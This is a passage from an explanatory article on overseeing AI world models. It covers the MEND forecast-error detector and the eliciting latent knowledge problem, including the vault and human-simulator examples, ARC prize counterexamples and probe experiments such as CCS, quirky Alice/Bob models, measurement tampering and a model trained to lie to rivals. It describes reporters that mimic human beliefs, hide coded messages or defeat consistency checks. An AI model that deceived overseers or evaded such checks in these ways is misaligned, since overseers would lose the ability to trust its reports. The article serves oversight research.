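An AUROC of 0.80 is high enough for deciding which forecasts to inspect first, but not for approving them automatically. The labels also mark half of all forecasts as wrong by definition, even if most errors are harmless. The figures therefore measure how well MEND finds larger-than-usual errors, which isn't quite the same as finding impossible scenes. An operator would still need past forecasts with known outcomes to choose an alarm threshold.

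Locating the error works better in PointMaze because the error is concentrated around a small moving agent. In long rollouts, the most suspicious-looking 20% of patches contained over 80% of the total error. MEND located errors about as accurately at the deepest steps as at the first, although the total error more than doubled. This could help an operator viewing a decoded forecast decide which part of the picture to doubt.

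The same corrections can adjust the forecast itself. One adjustment reduced the error by 6.4% in Wall and 3.0% in PointMaze, and improved nearly every forecast slightly. The team didn't test a planner with the corrected forecasts, so we don't know whether they lead to better control.

### A plausible forecast for the wrong action

MEND's results come from the "reachable from here" term alone, which ignores the action. Suppose again that the forecast for a forward push is (4, 0), which is the result of pushing right. Recorded pushes to the right lead from (1, 1) to (4, 0), so the denoising network computes only a small correction and the wrong forecast passes.

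The "reachable by this action" term should catch this error, but on Wall its AUROC was 0.490, no better than chance. Alrasheed and colleagues explain that the predictor receives the action as an input, so even a wrong forecast usually contains enough traces of the action for the inverse network to recover it. Giving the action directly to the denoising network didn't help either (AUROC 0.799). They expect the second term to be more useful in environments where chance affects the outcome, but they tested only deterministic ones. They also didn't count the two kinds of hallucination separately, so the AUROC of 0.80 doesn't show how many incorrect action outcomes MEND missed.

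This weakness could matter a great deal near an accident. The planned push will topple the cup, but a slightly gentler one might leave it standing. Both results are reachable from the current state, so a forecast that the cup stays upright looks normal. MEND is better suited to detecting forecasts in which a cup passes through a wall than forecasts in which it stays upright when it should fall.

### What passing and failing prove

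The table shows the expected results of the tests for five faults. These results follow from how the tests work, not from experiments, and assume that the inverse and denoising networks are accurate.

| Fault | Long and short forecasts agree | Different actions give different futures | Action is recoverable | State is reachable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed encoder | Passes | Fails | Fails | Passes |
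| Predictor copies the current latent | Passes | Fails | Usually fails | Passes if standing still is possible |
| Predictor lets objects pass through walls | Can pass | Can pass | Can pass | Usually fails |
| Predictor swaps the results of left and right pushes | Can pass | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Encoder omits whether the cup is full | Can pass | Can pass | Can pass | Can pass |

The four tests together catch more faults than any one alone. The full-cup error can still pass all four, because they compare latents with one another and none of the latents contains the missing fact. Latent rollout consistency has the same limit even though it uses the real outcome. Consistency tests on statements, such as contrast-consistent search for language models, also can't establish truth from agreement alone.

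A failed test is stronger evidence, but its strength depends on the test. When a long forecast and a chain of short ones disagree, at least one of them must be wrong. When an inverse or denoising network flags a forecast, the error may be in that network instead. MEND learns from recorded transitions what normally follows, so if those recordings contain no spills, a correct forecast of a spill could look unreachable. An operator who discarded every flagged forecast might therefore discard a correct forecast of an accident.

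## What is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, and does it apply here?

A forecast can pass every consistency test and still predict an accident. To learn about the accident, an overseer needs a true answer to a question about the forecast, even when nobody can check the answer. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the general problem of getting such answers. Its example is a model that predicts video, so applying the paper's ideas to latent forecasts takes some care.

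### A diamond that only looks safe

In the example, an AI system called the SmartVault guards a diamond by operating a building full of sensors, doors and traps. Its *predictor*, which here means the whole video model, receives the camera's footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and outputs the footage it predicts would follow. A search procedure runs many sequences through the predictor. People rate some of the predicted videos, a second model learns to imitate their ratings, and the system carries out the sequence whose video the second model rates highest.

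Many action sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so people rate them by the predicted video alone. Suppose one sequence lets a thief put a screen showing a picture of the diamond in front of the camera and walk off with the real one. The predicted video gets a high rating, and it is also correct, since the camera will show exactly that. To compute it, the model presumably had to represent the screen internally. Christiano and colleagues use the term *latent knowledge* for such information, which is inside the model but missing from its output.

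A robot that plans towards a goal picture has the same weakness, because it could score as well by holding a photograph of the cup in front of its camera as by moving the cup.

The *reporter* is an extra network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People train it on cases they fully understand, such as recordings in which a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. They hope it will also give true answers in cases they don't understand.

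### Two reporters with the same training score

A reporter can answer all the training questions correctly in at least two ways. A *direct translator* finds the part of the predictor's state that represents the diamond and converts it into an answer. A *human simulator* uses only the actions and the predicted video, and computes what a person would conclude from them.

Christiano and colleagues make this precise by supposing that both the predictor and the person reason with a Bayes net, a set of variables linked by probabilities. The predictor's net might have a variable for what is at each point in the room, while the person's net has a single variable for where the diamond is. The direct translator searches those points for the diamond and sets the person's variable to its location. The human simulator copies only the video and the actions into the person's net, then infers the rest as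 the person would.

| What happens | Predicted video | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody breaks in | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it behind a convincing screen | Diamond | No | Yes |

Training can include only the first two rows, because people would label the third one wrongly. The reporters agree on those rows, so they get the same score. If the training data does contain a mislabelled case, the human simulator reproduces the mistake and scores better than the direct translator.

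Christiano and colleagues want a method that works however the predictor reasons, but they don't argue that training will usually produce a human simulator. They test ideas in a game between a *builder*, who proposes a method, and a *breaker*, who describes a possible world where it fails. A failure counts only if the question is clear, the answer is plainly wrong and the model had the information to do better. A counterexample therefore shows that a method can fail, but not how likely it is to fail in practice.

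### Labels from better-informed people

One way to separate the two reporters is to train on cases that would fool an ordinary observer. A person operates the vault, tries to deceive the people watching, and then labels the recording. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of, and the operator exploits number 9. An observer who checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 concludes that nothing is wrong. A reporter that imitates this observer gets the label wrong, while a direct translator gets it right.

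But a better human simulator, which checks all 100 weaknesses, gets it right too. It fails only later, when the system exploits something no person understands, such as an obscure effect in the camera's transistors.

AI assistants could extend what people understand by running experiments and explaining the results. Christiano and colleagues object that this may require too much computation, even if the assistants are honest and competent. Training a network to predict how proteins fold may take far less computation than training one that can also explain each fold to a person. If computation is limited, people might never match the predictor, and the reporter could simulate the best-informed people possible within that limit.

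A more radical version searches directly for the change in people's beliefs that would most improve their predictions. But the beliefs that predict best may not include the concept of a diamond, in which case people who adopted them couldn't use them to label anything about diamonds.

### Penalties for simulating a person

If the labels can't separate the reporters, a penalty on how the reporter works might. Training would then minimise

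$$\text{error on the answers} + \lambda \times \text{penalty},$$

where $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight. With perfect labels both reporters have zero error, so the penalty decides between them.

Penalising complexity may not rule out the human simulator. The penalty favours the direct translator if mapping the predictor's concepts to human ones is simpler than modelling human reasoning, but the breaker can propose a predictor so large that the mapping is more complex. Christiano and colleagues give an example using the Game of Life, a grid in which each cell lives or dies depending on its neighbours. The predictor tracks every cell. People see only the number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, and they think in terms of objects that drift, flicker or collide. The direct translator has to store the exact cell pattern of every object, so its size grows in proportion to the size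 of the patterns. The human simulator needs only the rules for how objects behave, which grow more slowly, so it is simpler if the objects are large enough.

A penalty on computing time has much the same problem, because a bigger predictor takes longer to translate, while the time needed to simulate a person may stay fixed. Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about this penalty, because they can't rule out that somebody will find training questions so hard that simulating a person takes longer than reading the answer from the predictor.

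*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* also considers penalising a reporter for using results that the predictor computes late, since the video comes last. But suppose the thief rigs the camera to always show the diamond, and only then decides whether to steal it. The predictor's results at that point already determine what people will believe, but not whether the diamond will be stolen. A reporter penalised for using later results would therefore report what people will believe.

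Another possible penalty relies on a human simulator working with any predictor that outputs video, while a direct translator works with only one. But a human simulator can avoid this penalty by memorising a few features of its own predictor and giving nonsense answers for all others.

### Checking the answers against one another

People can also look for suspicious patterns across many answers. Suppose a thief will take the diamond unless the vault stops the theft, and a harmless-looking pattern of memory accesses corrupts the camera. When this pattern occurs, the predictor assigns a 49% chance to tampering and a 1% chance to a successful defence, so the video shows a diamond about half the time. People who don't understand the pattern would assign 1% to each.

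In half of the cases, the video shows a diamond. The human simulator explains each of these videos as a person would, as equally likely to result from tampering or from a successful defence. Averaged over all cases, it gives each explanation a probability of 25%, but it almost never reports both together, whereas independent events with those probabilities would coincide about 6% of the time. This strong negative correlation comes from explaining the video after the fact. The direct translator's answers don't have this correlation, so training could penalise it.

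A reporter could pass this check without translating anything. It would start from the person's conclusions, find the correlations that would look suspicious, and change enough answers to cancel them. The computation this takes depends mainly on the size of the person's model, so for a large enough predictor it takes less than translation. Christiano and colleagues admit that this argument has gaps and that cheating some other consistency check might take too much computation.

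### Answers that depend on the latent for the wrong reason

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge) offered outsiders $5,000 to $50,000 for training methods that could handle every counterexample described by then.

Many entrants started from the example of a screen placed in front of the camera. If two futures produce the same video but the diamond is missing in only one, a direct translator gives different answers about the diamond, while a human simulator gives the same answer. So they proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary, for instance when the predictor's internal state changes.

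The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a reporter that gets this reward by using the internal state as a random seed. Suppose the robot's arm hides the cup, and people would estimate a 70% chance that the cup is upright. The reporter takes the sixth decimal place of one number in the latent and answers "upright" for the digits 0 to 6 and "toppled" for 7 to 9. Its answers vary from latent to latent and match people's uncertainty, but they are unrelated to whether the cup is actually upright.

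The same trick can defeat a careless swap control on a verbal reader. Swapping in another latent would often change this reporter's answer, as it should change an honest reader's, so the control is informative only if someone knows the right answer for both latents.

Other entrants required the reporter's answers to be useful, for example in helping a second model guess the predictor's internal state. The reporter could then hide a code in its choice of words. Restricting it to short, fixed answers prevents this, but it could still hide a code in its answers to questions nobody can check, such as what is happening on the far side of the Moon.

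| Proposal | Why it might work | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Penalise answers that jump when the latent barely changes | If the thief raises the screen slightly faster each time, a human simulator's answer flips when the screen first escapes the camera | A small change in the latent may mean a large change in the world, like adding "not" to a sentence |
| Compress the state until it can answer questions but not show what people would see | A human simulator loses its input | The compressor can simulate the person itself and keep only the conclusions |
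| Train a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors | Each reporter needs only a small update, so an honest one might stay honest | The predictor may start to use a new way of predicting, for which simulating a person is cheaper |
| Edit the state so that one answer changes, rerun the predictor and check the other answers | The consequences should make sense | The reporter can detect the edit and act out the consequences a person would expect |

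The first counterexample in the table has a parallel in the jumpy DINOv2 latents that Toso and colleagues found when balancing a pole.

The Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won the $50,000 reserved for a proposal that contained an especially promising new idea or that could only be refuted with one. The prize-winning proposals survived the published counterexamples, but the organisers had new counterexamples to those too. They had already considered most of the ideas. Many entrants arrived at the same ideas, which suggests that the obvious approaches are exhausted, but they had all read the same report, which may have led them to those ideas.

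For practical use, Christiano and colleagues suggest training many reporters with different data and penalties, and blocking an action if any of them reports tampering. Only one reporter has to be right to catch tampering, but false alarms also add up. If ten reporters each raised a false alarm in 2% of safe cases, independently of one another, they would together block about 18% of safe actions ($1 - 0.98^{10}$).

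### What changes when there is no video

Christiano and colleagues expect the problem to arise for any system trained by gradient descent whose knowledge helps it do well in training. They also describe a three-network version of the vault's model in enough detail to compare it with a JEPA.

| Network in the vault's model | What it computes | Rough counterpart in a JEPA |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | A latent, from earlier footage and the actions | Predictor |
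| Inference | A latent, from the same inputs and the footage of what happened | Encoder |
| Observation | The footage, from the latent | None |

The reporter in this version takes the latent directly as input, so it could in principle be attached to a JEPA's forecast. The rest of the comparison is inferred from how the models work rather than from experiments.

An overseer of a JEPA needs two translations and starts with neither. The first, $D(z)$, turns the latent $z$ into observations, showing what the camera would record. The second, $R(z, q)$, uses the latent to answer a factual question $q$, such as whether the cup is upright. The vault's owners lack only $R$, because their model includes $D$.

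A perfect decoder would supply only $D$. The overseer would then see exactly what the camera will show, including the picture on the thief's screen. Work on better decoders could therefore, at best, bring an overseer of latent forecasts to the starting point of the vault problem.

The forecast also differs in what it can contain. Many JEPAs encode one frame at a time. If the arm hides the cup and two pushes lead to exactly the same frame, a perfect forecast is the same for both, even if the cup is upright after one push and toppled after the other.

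If the forecast never contained a fact, missing that fact isn't a failure to elicit knowledge from the forecast. The fact may still be in the predictor's inputs or intermediate activations, so a reporter should read those too. Models with memory, such as DreamerV3, can also carry a hidden fact forward in the latent if it helps them predict later frames.

Christiano and colleagues would count a wrong answer as a failure only if the model had the information, and one sign that it did is that the fact affected the training loss. For a video model, which has to get the pixels right, this includes any fact that affects the pixels. A fact affects a JEPA's loss only if it changes the encoder's latents, which excludes details the encoder drops as well as facts the sensors miss, like the temperature of the overheating wax. The problem thus covers fewer cases for a JEPA than for a video model, and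 an overseer should find out whether the model has the information before concluding that the reporter failed.

The problem remains even with one-frame encoders. A frame may contain clues that the encoder captures but people overlook, such as a slight change in a shadow. A direct translator would use such a clue in its answers, while a human simulator would answer like a person who had missed it.

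### Is a human simulator harder to learn from latents?

In the vault, the human simulator gets the predicted video ready-made. With a latent forecast, it first has to reconstruct what people would have seen. Under a complexity penalty, training prefers the direct translator if

$$C_{\text{translate}} < C_{\text{person}} \quad \text{(with video)}, \qquad C_{\text{translate}} < C_{\text{person}} + C_{\text{see}} \quad \text{(without)},$$

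where $C_{\text{translate}}$ is the complexity of direct translation, $C_{\text{person}}$ that of simulating a person's reasoning, and $C_{\text{see}}$ that of reconstructing what the person would see. If translation takes 12 million parameters, the person 10 million and the reconstruction 5 million, the human simulator wins with video (10 against 12) and loses without it (15 against 12).

So removing the video helps the direct translator, but probably not by much. A human simulator doesn't have to reconstruct every pixel, only the features that would affect a person's answer. Those can be easy to read, as the linear probes for the block's position in Push-T showed. The advantage is also limited, because the difficulty of reconstructing the view stays roughly the same while the breaker can make translation as complex as necessary. If translation took 100 million parameters, the extra 5 million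 for reconstructing the view wouldn't matter.

In trying to help the reporter, an overseer can also accidentally lose the advantage by giving it decoded pictures along with the latent. The pictures restore the shortcut that the missing video had removed.

Small models may not have this problem. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (November 2022) proposes some toy versions, including a grid world in which a robot has to protect a diamond that sits on a pressure plate in view of two cameras. Objects of the right colour and weight can fool all the sensors. According to the post, there is very little reason to expect a human simulator to be easier to learn than a direct translator in such a setting, so ordinary training should work.

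For today's robots, the greater risk is probably that a reporter trained on the latents of recorded frames could simply be unreliable on forecasts, as a decoder or probe can be. Such a reporter is neither a direct translator nor a human simulator.

### Many translations fit the same answers

Training only compares a reporter's answers with people's answers, and many translations fit any finite set of answers. This comparison therefore can't single out one correct translation, although the term "direct translator" suggests that there is one.

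In the cup example, suppose the cup is upright at (1, 1), (3, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 2), and toppled at (3, 0). One reporter answers "upright" whenever the second number is above 0.5. Another answers "upright" whenever the first number minus the second is less than 2.5. Both get all five cases right, but for a forecast of (4, 1) the first reporter answers "upright" and the second answers "toppled". Neither simulates a person, so ruling out human simulators wouldn't settle which is right. More examples would eliminate one of these rules, but countless other rules would still fit.

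Latent forecasts make the choice harder. In the vault, the predictor's net and the person's net both contain the video, which gives any translation a shared reference point. LeWorldModel's training doesn't fix what the numbers in its latent mean. Rotating the latent space by a matrix $Q$ leaves the prediction error unchanged, since $\|Q\hat z - Qz\| = \|\hat z - z\|$, and the bell curve that SIGReg pushes the latents toward is the same in every direction. The only link to the visible world is the encoder, which lets people compare a frame with its latent. If no real frame would produce a forecast, such as an average of the latents for an upright and a toppled cup, people have no frame to compare it with.

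Christiano and colleagues concede that they can't define the right translation in general. Intuitively, it combines the correspondence between the predictor's state and reality with the correspondence between reality and the person's concepts. They argue that research can proceed without a definition because the right answer is obvious in some cases. In their Game of Life example, each object that people recognise is a particular pattern of cells, so it is clear whether a reporter has found it.

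"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also restricts itself to narrow questions. A reporter may say either that a chair replaced piece by piece is still the same chair or that it isn't, because the answer is unclear, but it would be plainly wrong to say that nothing happened to a chair that someone swapped for a lookalike. Similarly, two translations may disagree about a cup leaning against a wall, provided they agree about one that has smashed on the floor.

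A translation also has to fit the predictor's later forecasts. If a forecast really contains a toppled cup, forecasts of a further push should show it rolling. This requirement would rule out many accidental rules like the two above. It wouldn't rule out a human simulator, because people expect toppled cups to roll too.

The objection is correct that answers alone can't identify a translation, and Christiano and colleagues turned to penalties for that reason. But the objection doesn't rule out that some set of constraints could work for questions as simple as whether the cup fell.

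### From translation to explanation

By late 2022 the Alignment Research Center was pursuing an approach that avoids translation. It proposed asking whether the diamond appears on camera for the normal reason. Normally the diamond looks the same from frame to frame because light reflects off a stable arrangement of atoms. If a thief swaps it for a fake between two frames, the footage looks the same because someone built the fake to match. An overseer would only need to know that the usual explanation no longer applies, not what happened.

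The method, *mechanistic anomaly detection*, can start from any number a model computes, so it doesn't require video. For a latent planner, the number could be the distance between the forecast and the goal latent. The overseer would explain why this distance is small in trusted cases, then flag any plan that makes it small for another reason. Nobody has shown that this works for a JEPA. The pattern to explain would also be less specific, since it would consist of a few hundred numbers close to a target rather than millions of pixels that agree across several cameras.

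The plan requires a formal account of what an explanation is and a way to find one in a large network, and the group has since spent most of its effort on these two problems. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) presents work on estimating the probability of failures too rare for random testing to find, with experiments on language models of one to four layers. Also in 2025, the Alignment Research Center reported on its blog that its theoretical progress had been unusually fast, and it pointed readers to a series of posts by David Matolcsi, a former researcher, about obstacles to the plan.

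The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) describes further changes over about 15 months, driven by the Matching Sampling Principle. This is roughly the idea that analysing a network's internals should predict its average behaviour at least as well as running it on random samples.

In 2021 Christiano estimated perhaps a 50% chance that the original problem is solvable in the worst case, and a 25% chance of a major advance within a year. The worst case is still unsolved. A 2026 paper on Anthropic's alignment blog lists eliciting latent knowledge among the tasks that are hard to supervise, unlike problems where public benchmarks can measure success.

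Christiano returned to lead the Center in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he gives it about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. He thinks good explanations of neural networks very likely exist, but that there is a less than 50% chance that finding them is practical. He expects finding explanations to be the bottleneck, so he has recently spent little time on how to use them to distinguish between causes of the same observation, which is the part closest to the vault example.

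## Have methods for eliciting latent knowledge worked in experiments?

A method that fails in the worst case could still work on current models. To test this, researchers build models whose outputs are wrong in known ways, then check whether a probe can recover the right answer from the models' internal vectors. Nearly all of these experiments use language models, so their results apply to latent forecasts only by analogy.

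### Searching for truth without labels

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a probe without using labels for which statements are true. CCS relies on the rule that either a statement or its negation is true, but not both.

1. Turn each yes-or-no question into a *contrast pair*, such as "Is the cup upright? Yes" and "Is the cup upright? No".
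2. Run both texts through the language model and record its activations at the last word.
3. Subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. Otherwise, the probe could just detect which word comes last.
4. Train a linear probe that gives each text a probability of being true, by minimising

$$[\,p(\text{yes}) - (1 - p(\text{no}))\,]^2 + \min(p(\text{yes}),\, p(\text{no}))^2.$$

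Here $p(\text{yes})$ and $p(\text{no})$ are the probabilities that the "Yes" and "No" texts, respectively, are true. The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the second stops the probe from outputting 0.5 every time.

Suppose the activations contain one direction that tracks whether the cup is upright and another that tracks whether a camera would show an upright cup.

| Direction | p(yes) | p(no) | First term | Second term | Loss |
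|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks the truth | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Tracks the camera | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Always undecided | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The search selects the camera direction because its loss is 20 times smaller. If a picture of an upright cup hides a toppled one, the truth direction might give 0.2 and 0.9, again a loss of 0.05, while the camera direction still gives 0.95 and 0.05. The search still selects the camera direction, whose answer is now wrong.

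A model that predicts camera footage could plausibly have both directions, one for the world and one for the camera. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out that such a model has to represent the camera as well as the world. The model is trained to predict the footage, so the camera direction may well be the clearer of the two.

In the original experiments, CCS was more accurate than the models' own calibrated answers, averaging 71.2% against 67.2% over five language models and ten sets of questions. A probe trained with labels averaged 83.7%. The loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues tried both and reported the better score.

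"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" also tested CCS with prompts that began with wrongly answered questions, which were meant to mislead the models. These prompts lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. Most of the other models weren't misled, so they provided little evidence about what happens when a model's output becomes unreliable.

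### Any set of answers can satisfy the loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss doesn't single out knowledge. Take any rule $h$ that assigns each question a 1 or a 0, and let the probe output $p(\text{yes}) = h$ and $p(\text{no}) = 1 - h$. The loss is then

$$[\,h - (1 - (1 - h))\,]^2 + \min(h,\, 1 - h)^2 = 0.$$

With only 20 questions, there are about a million such rules ($2^{20}$), each with zero loss. A second theorem, which uses a slightly corrected loss, shows that for any probe and any other set of answers, another probe gives those answers with the same loss.

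These theorems show that bad probes exist, but not that training finds them or that a linear probe can express them. A linear probe can use a feature only if the activations encode it differently for the "Yes" and "No" texts. If the probe gives both texts the same probability $p$, the loss is $(2p-1)^2 + p^2$, which is at least 0.2.

Farquhar and colleagues tested whether CCS probes would pick up planted distractions. They asked Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, whether film reviews were positive, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and many of them instead sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word.

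In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of Alice, a supposed expert whom everyone copies. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may only have detected whether the answer repeated Alice's word.

Another experiment avoided that shortcut. The prompt showed Alice classifying texts by topic and always misclassifying those about companies because she dislikes capitalism. It then presented a new text without Alice's answer. On texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would have given. The probes differed only in their random starting weights, so an overseer who trained just one might have missed the problem.

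CCS also gave answers similar to those of principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the pairs differ most and does not require logical consistency. CCS's answers therefore seem to depend mostly on the contrast pairs and only a little on the loss.

Burns argued that a model would contain only a few truth-like features, so people could list them and pick out the model's own beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues reply that a language model benefits from representing the beliefs of many groups and famous people. This objection is weaker for a robot's predictor, which would gain less from representing anyone's opinions, but the predictor would still have to distinguish the world from what the camera shows.

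### Repairs and a stress test

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) changes step 3. It groups similar pairs and subtracts a separate average within each group. If the "Banana" pairs form one group and the "Shed" pairs another, this removes the difference between them. The most prominent remaining feature may still not be the truth. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) reformulates the search as an eigenvalue problem.

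*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested CCS, PCA, prompting, probes trained on easy labelled questions and other methods under harder conditions, and found none of them reliable. In one test, a model had to pick which of two solutions to a maths problem was correct. Adding a statement to the prompt that a character agreed with one solution, chosen at random, lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2.

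Even when prompts asked whether public statements were factually correct, almost every method tracked the statements' political leaning more closely than their accuracy. The team also tried cluster normalisation on some of the tests, and it didn't change their conclusions.

Canavan and colleagues also tested the methods on imbalanced training data, using computer commands that were either safe or malicious. This test is especially relevant to robots, which mostly record safe actions. If every "Yes, the cup stays upright" in the training data is true, subtracting the average in step 3 removes the signal for truth along with the signal for the word "Yes". When at least 99% of the training commands were safe, the only method to exceed an AUROC of 0.75 was a probe trained on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger. It reached 0.87 on a model with 70 billion parameters but only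 0.67 on one with 8 billion.

On maths problems, CCS did at least as well when every training solution was wrong as it did with balanced data, which surprised the team. It did much worse when every solution was right, the case that resembles a robot's record of safe pushes. Without labels, an overseer may not notice such a failure until there is an accident.

### Models that answer like Alice or Bob

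A less ambitious approach uses labels, but only where people can trust them. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues trained eight language models on each of 12 kinds of question, producing 96 "quirky" models. These models answer correctly if the prompt contains the name Alice and make a systematic mistake if it contains Bob. In addition problems with Bob in the prompt, for example, they accept a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so they reject 23 + 45 = 68 and accept 23 + 45 = 78.

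The main test trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and applied them to the hardest quarter of Bob's. An overseer is in a similar position when people can label simple, honest cases but need answers about difficult, misleading ones. Mallen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between Bob's and Alice's performance a probe recovered:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{AUROC of the probe} - 0.53}{0.87 - 0.53}$$

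On average, a probe trained to copy Bob scored 0.53 and one trained on the truth in Alice's contexts scored 0.87.

| Method | Labels used to find the direction | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | Yes | 75% |
| Logistic regression on single prompts | Yes | 68% |
| CCS, trained on Alice's easy questions | No | 54% |
| PCA, trained on Alice's easy questions | No | 54% |
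| PCA, trained on all questions | No | 36% |
| CCS, trained on all questions | No | 15% |

The best probe therefore recovered most of the latent knowledge that the model didn't output. When the questions weren't harder than the training ones, it recovered 89%. CCS did much worse when it trained on all the questions, even though its main advantage is that it can use unlabelled data. CCS was also sensitive to wording. On Mistral 7B, switching from one prompt format to a mixture cut the share it recovered from 67% to about zero, while the best method that used labels fell only from 87% to 83%.

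The probes worked best in the middle layers, as probes did in V-JEPA 2. In the last layers, they sometimes reproduced Bob's answers instead of the truth.

Mallen and colleagues also tried mechanistic anomaly detection, the alternative to translation that the Alignment Research Center proposed. They recorded the probes' outputs on Alice's easy questions and flagged cases far from the usual pattern. The best versions distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.95. The detector can't have been reacting only to the name, because it did worse (0.69–0.90) on the three kinds of question where the models barely learned to answer differently for Bob.

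These models were trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts, which may have made the truth unusually easy to find. A robot's predictor is never trained on the answer to "Is the cup upright?", so it may not represent uprightness as clearly.

### When every measurement is wrong

The vault problem is harder than the Bob test because the measurements can be false. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four text datasets with this feature. In one, short Python programs store a "diamond" in a list that represents the vault, and a protector and a robber then change the list. Three measurements check the vault's maximum shine, its maximum hardness and whether its printed contents include the word "Diamond". The robber can take the diamond and leave a hard rock, while other code makes the vault report the right shine and text.

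A language model first learns to predict the measurements. The detection method must then distinguish real positives, where the diamond is present, from fake positives, where all three measurements are wrong. The method gets reliable labels only for simple programs in which tampering never succeeds. In the diamond dataset's untrusted training data, 40% of the programs are real positives and 10% are fake positives.

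One technique uses failed tampering. If the measurements disagree, something has probably interfered with one of them. Roger and colleagues trained a probe to tell these cases from trusted ones, then applied it to cases where all the measurements looked good.

| Dataset | What counts as a fake positive | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | The diamond is gone but all checks pass | Four techniques beat the simple baselines |
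| Generated stories | An AI fools the auditor instead of making a profit | The probe for disagreement did best but was far from perfect |
| Text properties | An edit looks as if a certain rule triggered it | The probe for disagreement clearly beat the baselines |
| Function correctness | A faulty program passes its tests | No technique came close to a probe trained on the truth |

The paper's main text describes a wide performance gap between the diamond techniques and a probe trained on the truth, but its summary table describes a small one. In the generated stories, some probes trained on trusted cases had an AUROC below 0.5, meaning they tended to rate fake positives above real ones. In the function dataset, the language model predicted even the measurements poorly (AUROC 0.77), so its activations may not have contained much latent knowledge to elicit.

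The disagreement technique seems well suited to robots with several sensors. If a picture placed in front of the camera shows a cup in the gripper but the touch sensor registers nothing, the conflict can be detected without anyone knowing what happened. The forecast would have to cover both sensors, and a probe trained on such conflicts might still miss a failure that none of the sensors reveals.

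### One probe with two meanings

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that a probe can score far below chance on a deceptive model for a reason other than the model hiding the truth. In the experiment, the prompt gives a language model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and training rewards the model for telling an ally the bit and a rival the opposite.

| Listener | Secret bit | Answer the model should give |
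|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |

If a probe is trained only on allies, "the bit is 1" and "the model should answer 1" have the same labels, so the training data doesn't determine which of them the probe will track.

After Gemma-2-9B was trained until it lied to every rival, a probe trained only on allies scored an AUROC of 0.006 on rivals at the last layer, which means it ranked the rival cases almost perfectly in reverse. A probe trained on both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations, so they still contained the information. However, the second probe had about twice as many training examples, and it needed true labels for cases where the model lies, which an overseer often won't have.

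This result is compatible with Mallen and colleagues' result, because in several of the deceptive models the ally-only probe also scored 1.000 at earlier layers. But an overseer can't use a test on allies to find out which layer will be reliable with rivals. Jayabahu also compared two probes for Llama-3.1-8B that were both perfect on allies, and with rivals one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

The ambiguity in the vault example also arises for robots whenever the camera shows the truth in every labelled recording. An overseer needs recordings where the camera is misleading, with labels from another source. A sensor used only during training, like the infrared camera of Kim and colleagues, could provide those labels.

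Jayabahu's main experiments put the bit in the prompt, so the probe may have read a copy of the input rather than something the model computed. A predictor, however, would have to compute its forecast of a fall.

### Secrets, steering and backdoors

Other recent experiments test whether an investigator can extract information that a model does not reveal. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a secret-word model, like those used to test verbal readers, in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*. They recovered the word both by questioning the model and by examining its activations.

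*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger benchmark, which includes models that act on a fact, such as the user's gender, but deny knowing it. In every setting, the best technique was to write the opening words of the reply and let the model continue, which doesn't require looking inside the model. A JEPA has no reply to continue, so this technique can't be used on latent forecasts.

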